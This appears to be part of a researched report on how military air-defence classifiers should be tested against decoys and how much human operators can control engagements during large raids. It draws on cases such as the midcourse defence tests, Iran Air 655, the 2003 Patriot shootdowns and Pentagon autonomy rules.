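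The crew then has to find the drone with the interceptor's camera, because radar can guide the interceptor to the right area but, as Moskalenko explains, can't make the final identification. The pilot may then recognise a Gerbera and turn away, but the chase has already taken several minutes.

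## How should a threat classifier be tested against decoys?

The figures from Ukraine show roughly how many drones got through, but not how often a classifier mistook a Gerbera for a Shahed. To measure that, testers need trials in which they know what every object is. The result depends on which decoys they choose. Critics of America's Ground-based Midcourse Defense, built to destroy long-range missiles in space, have argued for more than 20 years that its testers chose decoys that were easy to tell from warheads.

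### The dispute over the midcourse tests

In 1997 and 1998 the Pentagon flew a kill vehicle, the part of the interceptor that steers itself into the target, past a mock warhead and a group of other objects without trying to hit them. Wright (2019), in *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018*, reports that the kill vehicle could not distinguish some of these objects from the warhead, and that later tests left the difficult decoys out. Wright was then co-director of the security programme at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the system. His account of the 18 intercept tests up to 2017 comes to this:

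| Tests | Decoys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000 (three) | One balloon, about six times as bright as the warhead | One intercept, two failures |
| 2001 (two) | A smaller balloon, probably over three times as bright | Two intercepts |
| March and October 2002 (two) | The same balloon and two small, dimmer ones | Two intercepts |
| December 2002–2005 (three) | Never reached, because the interceptors failed early | Three failures |
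| 2006–2007 (two) | None | One intercept, one glancing hit |
| 2008 (one) | Planned, but did not deploy | Intercept |
| 2010–2013 (three) | Planned | Three failures |
| 2014 (one) | Apparently two | Intercept |
| 2017 (one) | Apparently one, dimmer than the warhead | Intercept |

From far away, every object appears as a point of light to the kill vehicle's infrared sensor, so the software has to distinguish objects by their brightness and how it fluctuates. It can easily rule out a balloon six times as bright as the warhead if it already has descriptions of both, which the testers supplied before each flight. In July 2000, the balloon failed to inflate properly. Ronald Kadish, the general in charge, said on camera that this "presents a problem for the system that we didn't expect". The interceptor then failed for an unrelated reason, so the test didn't show whether the software could still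 have identified the warhead.

Wright's *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2019) concludes that the system has not demonstrated success against realistic decoys. Wright inferred some of the supporting detail, estimating several brightness ratios from balloon sizes or earlier flights and identifying the 2014 and 2017 decoys from video. But he also cites official documents that support the conclusion. In its report on the 2014 test, the Missile Defense Agency rated the discrimination task near the minimum level, and a Pentagon evaluation found no complex countermeasures in any test from 2010 to 2014.

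The agency's public defence has mostly concerned the system as a whole. After the 2017 intercept its director, Vice Admiral Jim Syring, said the test showed "a capable, credible deterrent", according to The Washington Times. A Pentagon memo from the following week credited the system with protecting the country against missiles using "basic countermeasures", according to a Reuters report relayed by ExecutiveGov. Syring told Congress there was still room for improvement. None of this contradicts Wright, who doesn't deny that the kill vehicle can recognise a balloon that looks nothing like a warhead.

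Starting with easy decoys also made engineering sense. Wright acknowledges that the tests were mainly meant to show that a kill vehicle could hit a warhead at all. If a test with difficult decoys fails, engineers have to work out whether the kill vehicle chose the wrong object or steered badly towards the right one. This argument was good in 1999 but much weaker in 2017, when the United States had been relying on the system for more than a decade.

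### What the tests have shown since 2019

In March 2019 the agency fired two interceptors at one long-range target. It reported that the first destroyed the warhead and that the second hit the most threatening object left in the debris. The next intercept test, in December 2023, demonstrated an interceptor that can fly with two or three stages. In June 2025 a new radar in Alaska tracked a target representing an intercontinental missile, but the intercept was simulated.

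The official judgement has hardly changed. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the latest public assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office, says the midcourse system can defend the country against a small number of missiles "employing simple countermeasures". CSIS's *DoD Report* shows that the office used the same qualification years earlier. The office's fuller assessments are classified, so the public doesn't know which countermeasures count as simple.

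In February 2024, the sea-based Aegis system picked out and intercepted a medium-range target with countermeasures. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* for fiscal 2024 calls this the system's most demanding engagement of that kind. The office does not describe the countermeasures, and adds that Aegis tests and simulations have not yet covered all the expected threats or raid sizes.

DOT&E now makes a broader version of Wright's complaint. It says the agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate new capabilities rather than to be realistic, and that adversaries develop threats faster than the agency can build targets and models to represent them. In December 2024 the office rejected the agency's test plan because the plan lacked resources for future flights. The agency has since obtained money for a replacement test ship and begun moving to more frequent tests, which will help only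 if they also include harder decoys.

### Why accuracy on familiar decoys misleads

Machine-learning researchers usually set aside a random sample of their recordings for testing. If they have 1,000 recordings of each of ten decoy types and set aside a fifth, about 800 recordings of every type remain in the training data. The test then measures how well the classifier recognises new recordings of decoy types it was trained on. This is useful to know, but it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would handle a new type.

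A better test leaves whole types out of the training data. With ten types, testers train the classifier on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each type has been left out once. They should report the worst result as well as the average, because an enemy who finds the type the classifier handles worst can send hundreds of that type. A random split would have hidden the near-total failure of Luo and colleagues' network on one unfamiliar aircraft. Testers should leave out weapon types too, since mistaking a new weapon for something harmless is more dangerous than mistaking a new decoy for a weapon.

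Splitting the data by date comes even closer to wartime conditions. If engineers train the classifier on raids up to June and test it on raids from July onwards, the test includes whatever the enemy changed in between. It also includes changes in weather, flight paths and the mix of drones, so a poor result doesn't show which change caused it. Leaving out one decoy type at a time is better for finding the cause.

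Test data loses value with use. If developers see the score, adjust the classifier and try again 50 times, they will gradually fit the classifier to the test. Somebody else therefore has to keep a separate test set that the developers never see.

### Counting the errors that matter

Even on the right decoys, accuracy gives every error the same weight. The classifier from the earlier raid of 20 weapons and 40 decoys shows what this does. The table counts a false alarm as 1 and a missed weapon as either 5 or 20:

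| Threshold | Accuracy | Total cost if a miss counts as 5 | Total cost if a miss counts as 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 81% | 12 | 15 |
| Middle | 92% | 9 | 24 |
| High | 92% | 20 | 77 |

The high and middle thresholds are equally accurate, and the low threshold is clearly less accurate. But if a missed weapon is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the low threshold is the best, and the high threshold's weighted error total is five times as large. Commanders have to set these weights before the test, because a developer who sets them afterwards can choose weights that make the classifier look better. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, also warns that technical measures of an AI system may not correspond directly to how well it performs in operations.

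A crew that uses the earlier firing rule also needs calibrated probabilities. For example, about 10 per cent of the objects that the classifier gives a 10 per cent chance of being armed should be armed. A classifier can appear highly accurate and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose it gives 200 objects a 5 per cent chance of being armed, and testers find that 30 of them were. The true share is 15 per cent, so a crew with a firing threshold of 10 per cent would have held fire when it should have fired.

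A classifier's calibration can fail when the proportion of weapons in a raid changes, even if the decoys stay the same. For example, a classifier calibrated on raids in which one object in three is a weapon might give a drone a 10 per cent chance of being armed. If weapons make up 60 per cent of the raid, the same measurements imply a 25 per cent chance. Testers should therefore vary the mix of weapons and decoys, and the software needs a way to correct its probabilities when the enemy changes that mix.

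### How many trials it takes to rule out rare misses

Suppose a classifier faces $n$ independent trials, each with a real weapon among decoys of one type, and never misses the weapon. If its true miss rate is $m$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-m)^n$. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $m$ at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05, \qquad m \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

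A clean run of 100 trials is therefore compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3 per cent. Turned round, the formula gives the number of trials needed to show that the miss rate is below a chosen limit:

| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

These numbers apply to each decoy type separately, because a classifier that never confuses a weapon with a balloon may still confuse it with another type of decoy. Testing ten types at the 1 per cent level would take about 3,000 trials. The classifier's true miss rate must also be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.5 per cent would complete 299 trials without a miss only 22 per cent of the time.

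Live intercept tests cannot supply such numbers. The midcourse system had about 20 between 1999 and 2023, and at that pace 299 would take more than three centuries. Seven of the nine clear intercepts in Wright's list included decoys. If these were independent trials and the kill vehicle picked out the warhead each time, they rule out only a miss rate above 35 per cent, and only for decoys that look very different from a warhead. Small samples also limit the answers to simpler questions. DOT&E found that two versions of the SM-3 interceptor met their reliability targets, but not with statistical confidence, because crews had fired so few.

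Drone tests are much cheaper, but it is easy to overcount them. If a team records a drone 30 times on each of ten flights, it has 300 recordings that share ten sets of weather, ten flight paths and perhaps a single airframe. A common rough correction is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

where $k$ is the number of recordings per flight and $\rho$ is how strongly errors within a flight go together, from 0 to 1. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 300 recordings are worth about 19 independent trials. A clean run then rules out a miss rate above roughly 15 per cent, instead of 1 per cent.

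The arithmetic above does not cover untested decoy types. An estimate of how well a classifier will handle those must count each decoy type as one trial. If the classifier correctly handles ten types that are new to it, as many as 26 per cent of future types could still defeat it. Even that figure is optimistic, because it treats future decoys as a random sample, and an enemy will choose the ones that work.

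### What simulation can add

In simulation, testers can run thousands of trials overnight and vary one thing at a time, such as the number of decoys or the angle of approach. For this purpose, DOT&E recommends "parametric" targets, which are simulated threats whose features testers can change step by step. Testers could use them to find where performance starts to fall, which they cannot do with a single realistic target.

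Simulations are also the only practical way to test a defence against very large raids. In October 2023 an Aegis ship engaged two ballistic missiles and two drones standing in for cruise missiles, in what DOT&E describes as the largest test of its kind in the Indo-Pacific. By 2025, large Russian raids on Ukraine averaged nearly 370 drones and missiles. A small test can't show whether a radar swaps two tracks in a crowd, the classifier runs out of time, or several batteries choose the same target. Testers can look for these faults by feeding simulated echoes into real radar computers and command posts.

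Running 10,000 simulated trials without a miss only bounds the miss rate within the simulation. If the model gives a decoy the wrong echo, more runs will only narrow the estimate around a wrong value. Testers therefore need live flights to check the model and an independent body to accredit it, or confirm that it is good enough for a particular use. In November 2023, the US Army assessed a new radar in a three-day simulated air battle that used unaccredited models. DOT&E judged the assessment inadequate because nobody could be sure that the results represented reality.

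By 2024 the agency's testers had accredited more than 90 per cent of the models of sensors and weapons used in its ground tests. The gaps were in newer threats and in the debris left by an intercept, both of which directly affect discrimination. The agency was also developing a digital simulation of the whole defence, but stopped funding it in fiscal 2024 and had not resumed a year later. DOT&E says that nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a simulation.

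### Independent decoy teams and evidence from war

Leaving known decoy types out of training tests a classifier only against decoys that somebody has already built. A separate team, usually called a red team, can look for other weaknesses by designing new decoys and flying them against the defence. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, recommends red-teaming AI systems and then testing them against the threats the team uncovers. It also finds that defences trained against known attacks don't work against novel ones, and that making a model more robust often lowers its performance on ordinary inputs.

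The red team can begin with physical decoys rather than signals designed to fool a neural network. The National Academies note that research on attacks using such signals mostly assumes free access to the model, which an enemy is unlikely to have. A 2022 RAND study similarly concluded that attacks meant to hide objects from military AI are harder to carry out than academic work suggests, and that an adversary often has cheaper options. Physical decoys are an obvious example, but both kinds of attack are worth testing. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded defences against deceptive inputs through its GARD programme, and a later programme, SABER, aims to build a team that can attack military AI under realistic conditions.

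A red team is useful only if the decoys that fool the classifier stay in the test. If Wright's account is right, the fly-by flights of 1997 and 1998 revealed objects that the kill vehicle couldn't recognise, as a red team would, and the programme then left those objects out of its tests. Letting the developer's own managers decide which decoys to keep makes the same outcome more likely.

Decoys used in real attacks can serve as test cases that a red team doesn't have to invent. Investigators can tell from a drone's wreckage whether it carried a warhead, and use that to reliably label the radar recording of its flight. The sample will be uneven, because drones that explode, fall into the sea or crash in occupied territory leave less to examine. It is also hard to match each wreck to its recording when 20 drones came down in the same district.

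The Missile Defense Agency analysed how its systems performed in recent fighting in the Middle East, and DOT&E calls this work highly valuable for improving software and finding features to add to tests. But DOT&E also says it has no access to the US Army's data on Patriot's performance, including in Ukraine. It therefore has to evaluate Patriot without the best available record of how the system handles real raids.

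### Retesting and monitoring

Retraining a classifier on a new decoy changes the whole model, so it may start to miss a weapon it used to recognise. The National Academies recommend evaluating a retrained model under both the old and the new conditions. Flying 3,000 new tests each time is not feasible for a classifier that changes every month, but a computer can replay a whole library of recorded echoes against each new version.

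Conventional software needs the same kind of testing. The agency has continued to update THAAD in response to combat, and DOT&E says these updates should undergo operational testing. According to its fiscal 2024 assessment, the last flight test that used a THAAD interceptor was in fiscal 2019 and the next is due in fiscal 2027. Crews have fired many interceptors in combat since then, but those firings don't replace a test in which the testers know what every target was.

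Between tests, the defence has to watch for signs that the classifier is getting worse. The hardest part is establishing which objects were weapons and which were decoys, because errors can't be identified without knowing that. If the miss rate rises from 1 to 5 per cent, the chance of at least one miss among the next 20 weapons rises from 18 to 64 per cent. A single miss among those 20 is therefore a reason to investigate but only weak evidence of a change, and no misses would be only weak reassurance. A country that faces drones every night can collect enough cases within weeks, which is impossible for a country waiting for a first nuclear missile.

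Engineers can get a warning before they have counted the classifier's mistakes if the speeds or echoes of this week's drones differ from those in the training data, or if the share of "unknown" labels doubles. These checks will not catch a decoy that produces the same measurements as a familiar weapon. They also require radars to store their raw data and send it back, but the National Academies warn that forward units often lack the fast connections that commercial monitoring systems rely on.

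### What official rules require

The most detailed public requirements are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled systems and names missile defence among the programmes it applies to. A year earlier the National Academies had found that the test office had published no such guidance. The two documents compare as follows:

| Measure | Department of Defense manual | National Academies |
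|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar types | Independent test data must include examples unlike the training data | Warn that fielded models will certainly meet such cases |
| Large or dangerous scenarios | Requires a plan for combining simulation with live tests | Recommend investment in simulated data |
| Consequences of errors | Requires an evaluation, but sets no weights | Recommend standard tests of major risks |
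| Calibrated confidence | No specific requirement | List measurable uncertainty as promising research |
| Independent attacks | Requires tests of evasion and other attacks on AI | Recommend a permanent red-teaming activity |
| Data from operations | Requires a plan for updating data as missions change | Recommend recording data on fielded systems |
| Retesting | Requires criteria for when to test again | Recommend testing on old and new conditions |
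| Monitoring | Requires timely detection of changes in the data | Recommend continuous monitoring |

The manual forbids sharing the independent test data with developers or including any of it in the training data. A new recording of a familiar decoy would satisfy the second condition. The manual also requires unfamiliar examples, but doesn't require them to come from types left out of training entirely. It leaves the size of the test set and the acceptable miss rate to each programme. A missile-defence programme could therefore follow the manual and still run too few trials, or include only mildly unfamiliar decoys.

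The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test methods mature. It therefore applies to most of the classifiers discussed here, but perhaps not to software that learns by trial and error how to assign interceptors.

The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to work as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures, which include decoys. Guidebooks explain how programmes can do what a separate manual requires, according to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development. A companion guidebook on autonomous systems, completed in September 2025, lists Directive 3000.09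 among the relevant policies (Department of Defense, 2025).

The rules may be hard to put into practice. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), one of whom worked at the test office, argue that many methods from machine-learning research don't suit defence programmes, because one organisation builds the system and another tests it. The manual partly addresses this by requiring programme managers to give testers access to the model's training data and technical details.

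Other governments have published more general rules. NATO's 2021 principles call for testing and assurance of military AI throughout its life, and Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, in 2024. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so its testing requirements don't apply to a dedicated air-defence classifier.

### A smaller test office

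In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that had written the American manual to cut its staff from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025). Former officials told Defense One that this might weaken the office's second opinions but would not necessarily affect safety. The number of programmes the testing office oversaw fell by 37 per cent, according to a letter published by Senator Warren's office.

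A year later, Congress's auditor, GAO, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that, as a result, troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

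Missile defence remained under review, and the assessment in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) is as critical as the previous one. According to the office's tables, its staff observed 13 of 33 missile-defence test events in fiscal 2024 and 5 of 22 in fiscal 2025. The cuts probably didn't cause the decline, since staff had observed only 3 of the 14 events listed before June 2025. But the office was already missing most of the tests, and it now has fewer people to check whether the decoys are realistic.

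## What can human operators decide during a large raid?

If 60 objects arrive in ten minutes, one operator has an average of ten seconds for each. That is enough to read a label, a speed and a heading and press a button, but not to check the label against a camera image or call a neighbouring unit. Six operators would have a minute per object if they divided the tracks among themselves. But raids rarely arrive evenly. If half of the objects come in the first two minutes, a single operator has four seconds for each.

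### Approval, veto and advance rules

People can control such a defence by approving every shot, by watching and stopping the shots that look wrong, or by setting rules before the raid. The practical difference lies in what happens to an object that nobody has had time to review:

| Form of control | The operator's task during the raid | An object that nobody reviews in time |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Authorise each engagement | The defence holds fire |
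| Veto | Stop engagements that look wrong | The defence fires if the software has selected the object |
| Advance rules | Watch for situations the rules don't fit | The software applies the rules |

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) puts approval and veto next to each other on a ten-step scale, but they can have very different results in a large raid. The classifier in the earlier example flags 23 objects, of which 19 are weapons and 4 are decoys. An operator who needs 30 seconds to review each object can review 20 in ten minutes. Under approval, the defence doesn't fire at the other three, of which an average of 2.5 are weapons. Under a veto, it fires at all three and wastes interceptors on an average of about 0.5 decoys.

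A veto is clearly better in this example, but only because every object is either hostile or harmless to hit. If one of the three unreviewed objects were an airliner, requiring approval would be far better. Most air defence accidents have involved firing at something that should not have been hit.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

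The Vincennes had Aegis, a combat system designed to handle large raids. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the system's recordings with what the crew remembered. The recordings showed the aircraft climbing along a commercial route and transmitting a civil identification code, but several crew members had reported that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship. One operator had also reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He may have picked up that code from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

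Captain William Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire. The investigators thought stress and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role, because the crew expected an attack and read the numbers to fit that expectation. They found Aegis had worked as designed.

That finding somewhat understates the equipment's role. The large displays didn't show altitude, so an operator had to read it from a smaller screen and compare successive values to see whether the aircraft was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended studying ways to improve the displays. Still, David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, later wrote that he had correctly judged the aircraft not to be a threat, though his ship was not in the gun battle.

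### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot display had labelled the aircraft an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes on radars. The battery queried the aircraft's identification equipment and got no reply. The Patriot crew believed they were under attack and fired.

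The British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado reported in 2004 that Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery lacked the communications for a wider picture. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.

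On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The display had shown a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to *Army of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the first American directive on autonomous weapons, a command post told the battery to ready its launchers. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, without a separate order.

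The operators in the two cases had different forms of control, and neither prevented the error. In the Tornado case, the operators approved a shot at a wrongly labelled object. In the F/A-18 case, they could have stopped the shot but apparently didn't realise that preparing the launchers would amount to firing.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq had fired nine ballistic missiles at targets that Patriot defended. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, even a very reliable system would make mistakes. If ten batteries detected each flight, and each detection had a one in 100,000 chance of leading to a mistaken shot, there would be about four such shots. The board thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation was better suited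 to heavy missile attacks than to a campaign with few missiles and many friendly flights, and recommended more involvement by operators.

### The F-15s over Kuwait in 2026

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, the third day of the Iran war. All six crew members ejected safely. The American command for the region said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the fighters down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones (CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026)).

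The "air defences" that shot down the three US F-15Es were more likely another fighter than a missile battery. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) reports that people familiar with the incident said they believed at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* (AVweb) adds that a single aircraft may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. Iranian pilots later claimed on state television that their own intrusion had caused the confusion, but they have an obvious interest in saying so (Binnie, 2026, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*).

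The incident was friendly fire, but its cause hasn't been confirmed. If the reports are right, a pilot made the mistake, so the incident is evidence about human error in a confused raid rather than about automatic fire from the ground.

### Why people trust the display too much

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, spent much of his career on Patriot and studied the 2003 shootdowns for the Army. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that automation turned crews from operators into monitors, a job that people do badly when faults are rare. A monitor also needs more skill than an operator who follows a drill, because he has to understand the system well enough to know when it is wrong. Hawley believes the Army expected less of its crews because of automation, and trained them in fixed routines.

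The Tornado inquiry's findings on training closely fit Hawley's argument. But his evidence consists of investigations, interviews and long experience with one system. Nobody can test whether a more expert crew would have avoided hitting the Tornado, so the size of the benefit from better training is unknown.

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) studied 28 air-defence systems and several shootdowns, including those of 1988 and 2003. They argue that operators need to understand how the system selects targets, know what is happening around them, and have the time and ability to question a recommendation. They conclude that decades of automation have left many operators with little of this, and that governments now accept such minimal control as normal.

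The cases Bode and Watts selected cannot show how often supervision works. A mistaken shootdown produces wreckage and an inquiry, but an operator who stops a mistaken shot usually leaves no public record. Bode and Watts also had to rely on public descriptions of systems whose details are secret.

Experiments have measured how people rely on automated aids. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave a simulated flying task to students, some of whom had an automated aid that usually warned of important events but sometimes missed one. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the events it missed, while students without it noticed 97 per cent of the same events. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a person or an AI system.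 People with a little knowledge of AI were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and greater knowledge reduced the effect.

Neither group was a trained crew under attack, so the percentages don't transfer to a Patriot battery, but the direction of the effect probably does, because it matches what happened in the accidents. Even 59 per cent isn't an argument for removing the person, because with nobody watching, every one of those missed events would have gone unnoticed.

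### What the American rules allow

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that this standard has no agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the policy never used the phrase "human in the loop" before the 2023 revision.

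The directive distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected, from autonomous ones, which can select and engage targets without further intervention. Operator-supervised systems count as autonomous.

The directive normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before it enters service. It exempts operator-supervised systems used for local defence of crewed bases, ships or vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks, as long as they select equipment rather than people as targets. Exempt systems skip only the senior review and must still meet the requirements for testing, training and human judgement.

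The exemption is reasonable because a ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile. But supervision is also weakest in that situation, because an operator with four seconds per object can hardly judge individual shots, though he can switch the whole system off. The exemption may not cover a national shield such as Golden Dome, which is not obviously the local defence of a crewed base. If such a shield could select and engage targets by itself, it would seem to need the senior review.

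The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also leaves it unclear whether a commander who authorises fire at "the raid coming from the east" has selected a group of targets or has let the software choose. The directive's examples of a target group include a particular flight of enemy aircraft. Just Security raises the same problem with a tank formation that scatters before the weapons reach it. The problem is worse with drones, because decoys, friendly helicopters and stray civil aircraft may be in the same airspace.

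The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, and the rules described above are from the 2023 version. *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should treat software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would suit air defence, where the dangerous error usually happens well before the interceptor is launched.

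Critics want binding limits instead. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

### The UN talks at the end of 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

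Support for negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons grew in 2026. During a meeting in March, the number of states in favour of negotiating on the basis of an existing draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The expert group working on the draft adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair told a preparatory meeting recorded by the United Nations. Campaigners then asked the November conference in Geneva for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

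The Geneva conference on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the talks will continue until 2028 (Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). According to the Greek site InfoCom (2026), about 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The final text aims for rules within two years but leaves open whether they will be legally binding.

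Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not forbid automatic fire at missiles. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or aimed at people. For the rest, it proposed limiting their targets, area and duration of use, and requiring effective supervision. A defence that shoots at incoming missiles over a closed military area could meet these conditions, but one that shoots at anything drone-sized over a city with an open airport could not.

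### Which decisions to leave to people

One proposal is to require human approval for scarce interceptors and let cheap ones fire automatically. If guns and interceptor drones deal with 50 of the 60 objects, the operator has ten minutes for the other ten, or one minute each to check whether an object is worth a Patriot missile.

The scarcest interceptors are meant for ballistic missiles, which leave crews the least time to decide. A crew with 97 seconds between the first radar echo and impact can't spend 60 of them on approval. It makes more sense to require approval for using a scarce interceptor against a slow target, and to cover ballistic missiles with rules set in advance. Those rules would need a safeguard against false tracks, such as confirmation by a second radar, because the F/A-18 shot down in 2003 also looked like a ballistic missile on the display.

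Even cheap interceptors can endanger friendly aircraft. Ukraine's helicopters hunt drones in the same airspace as its gun crews and interceptor drones, and a gun can bring down a helicopter, so automatic fire there has to stop at agreed boundaries.

A commander can also set an interceptor budget before the raid. With 16 interceptors at a battery, he might reserve ten for ballistic missiles and let the crew use six on everything else. Then even convincing decoy drones can't empty the magazine. But an attacker who guesses the limit can send six decoys ahead of the cruise missiles, and the reserve may then go unused while the missiles hit a power station. The commander therefore needs the authority to release part of the reserve and, under the earlier firing rule, should hold back less when a delivery is due soon.

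Waiting for a second sensor to confirm a target does little harm when there is time. If a drone is 20 minutes away and an interceptor needs four minutes to reach it, the crew can wait up to 16 minutes for a camera image. They need to fall back on a rule set in advance only if that time runs out. Requiring confirmation for every object would be harmful, since in the earlier example the defence missed almost two weapons out of 20 when it fired only if both sensors agreed. Confirmation is most useful before firing at something that might be a crewed aircraft, because failure to answer an identification query is poor evidence that an aircraft is hostile, as the Tornado case showed.

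No-fire zones around civil air routes are meant to prevent the worst kind of mistake, shooting down an airliner. But a zone that a captain could override would not have saved Iran Air 655, because Captain Rogers gave the order to fire. An exception would have to depend on independent evidence, such as an answer from air traffic control. An attacker may also send weapons along the route, so closing the airspace to civil flights is safer than trying to sort the traffic in it. Ukraine did this in February 2022. Iran left its airspace open on 8 January 2020, while expecting an American attack, and one of its batteries shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran's civil aviation authority said that the battery's radar was misaligned by more than 100 degrees and that the operator fired without the required approval. If that account is right, grounding the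 airliner would have prevented the deaths where the approval rule did not.

Training should include decoys and false alarms, and crews should learn afterwards what each object was. Without that feedback, a crew can shoot at Gerbera decoys for a year and become more confident without becoming more accurate. To keep screeners alert to rare threats, airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags, then tells screeners whether they spotted them. An air-defence unit could do the same with false tracks in a simulator, but putting them on a live display during a war would be reckless.

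Logs make such feedback possible. They should record the raw sensor data, the label, what the screen showed and what the operator did, because an error can enter at any of these points. Without the Aegis recordings, the Vincennes investigators couldn't have established that the aircraft had been climbing. Such follow-up isn't guaranteed. When Congress's auditor surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems in service, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey wasn't specific to air defence.

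### Does oversight cost more than it saves?

A delay of a few seconds per engagement can substantially reduce how many objects a defence engages. In the earlier example, five fire channels could engage 40 of the 60 objects in four minutes, at 30 seconds each. If each channel waits five seconds for approval before every engagement, it completes six engagements instead of eight, and the total falls to 30. With 20 weapons mixed evenly among the 60 objects, the number of weapons that nobody fires at rises from 6.7 to 10.

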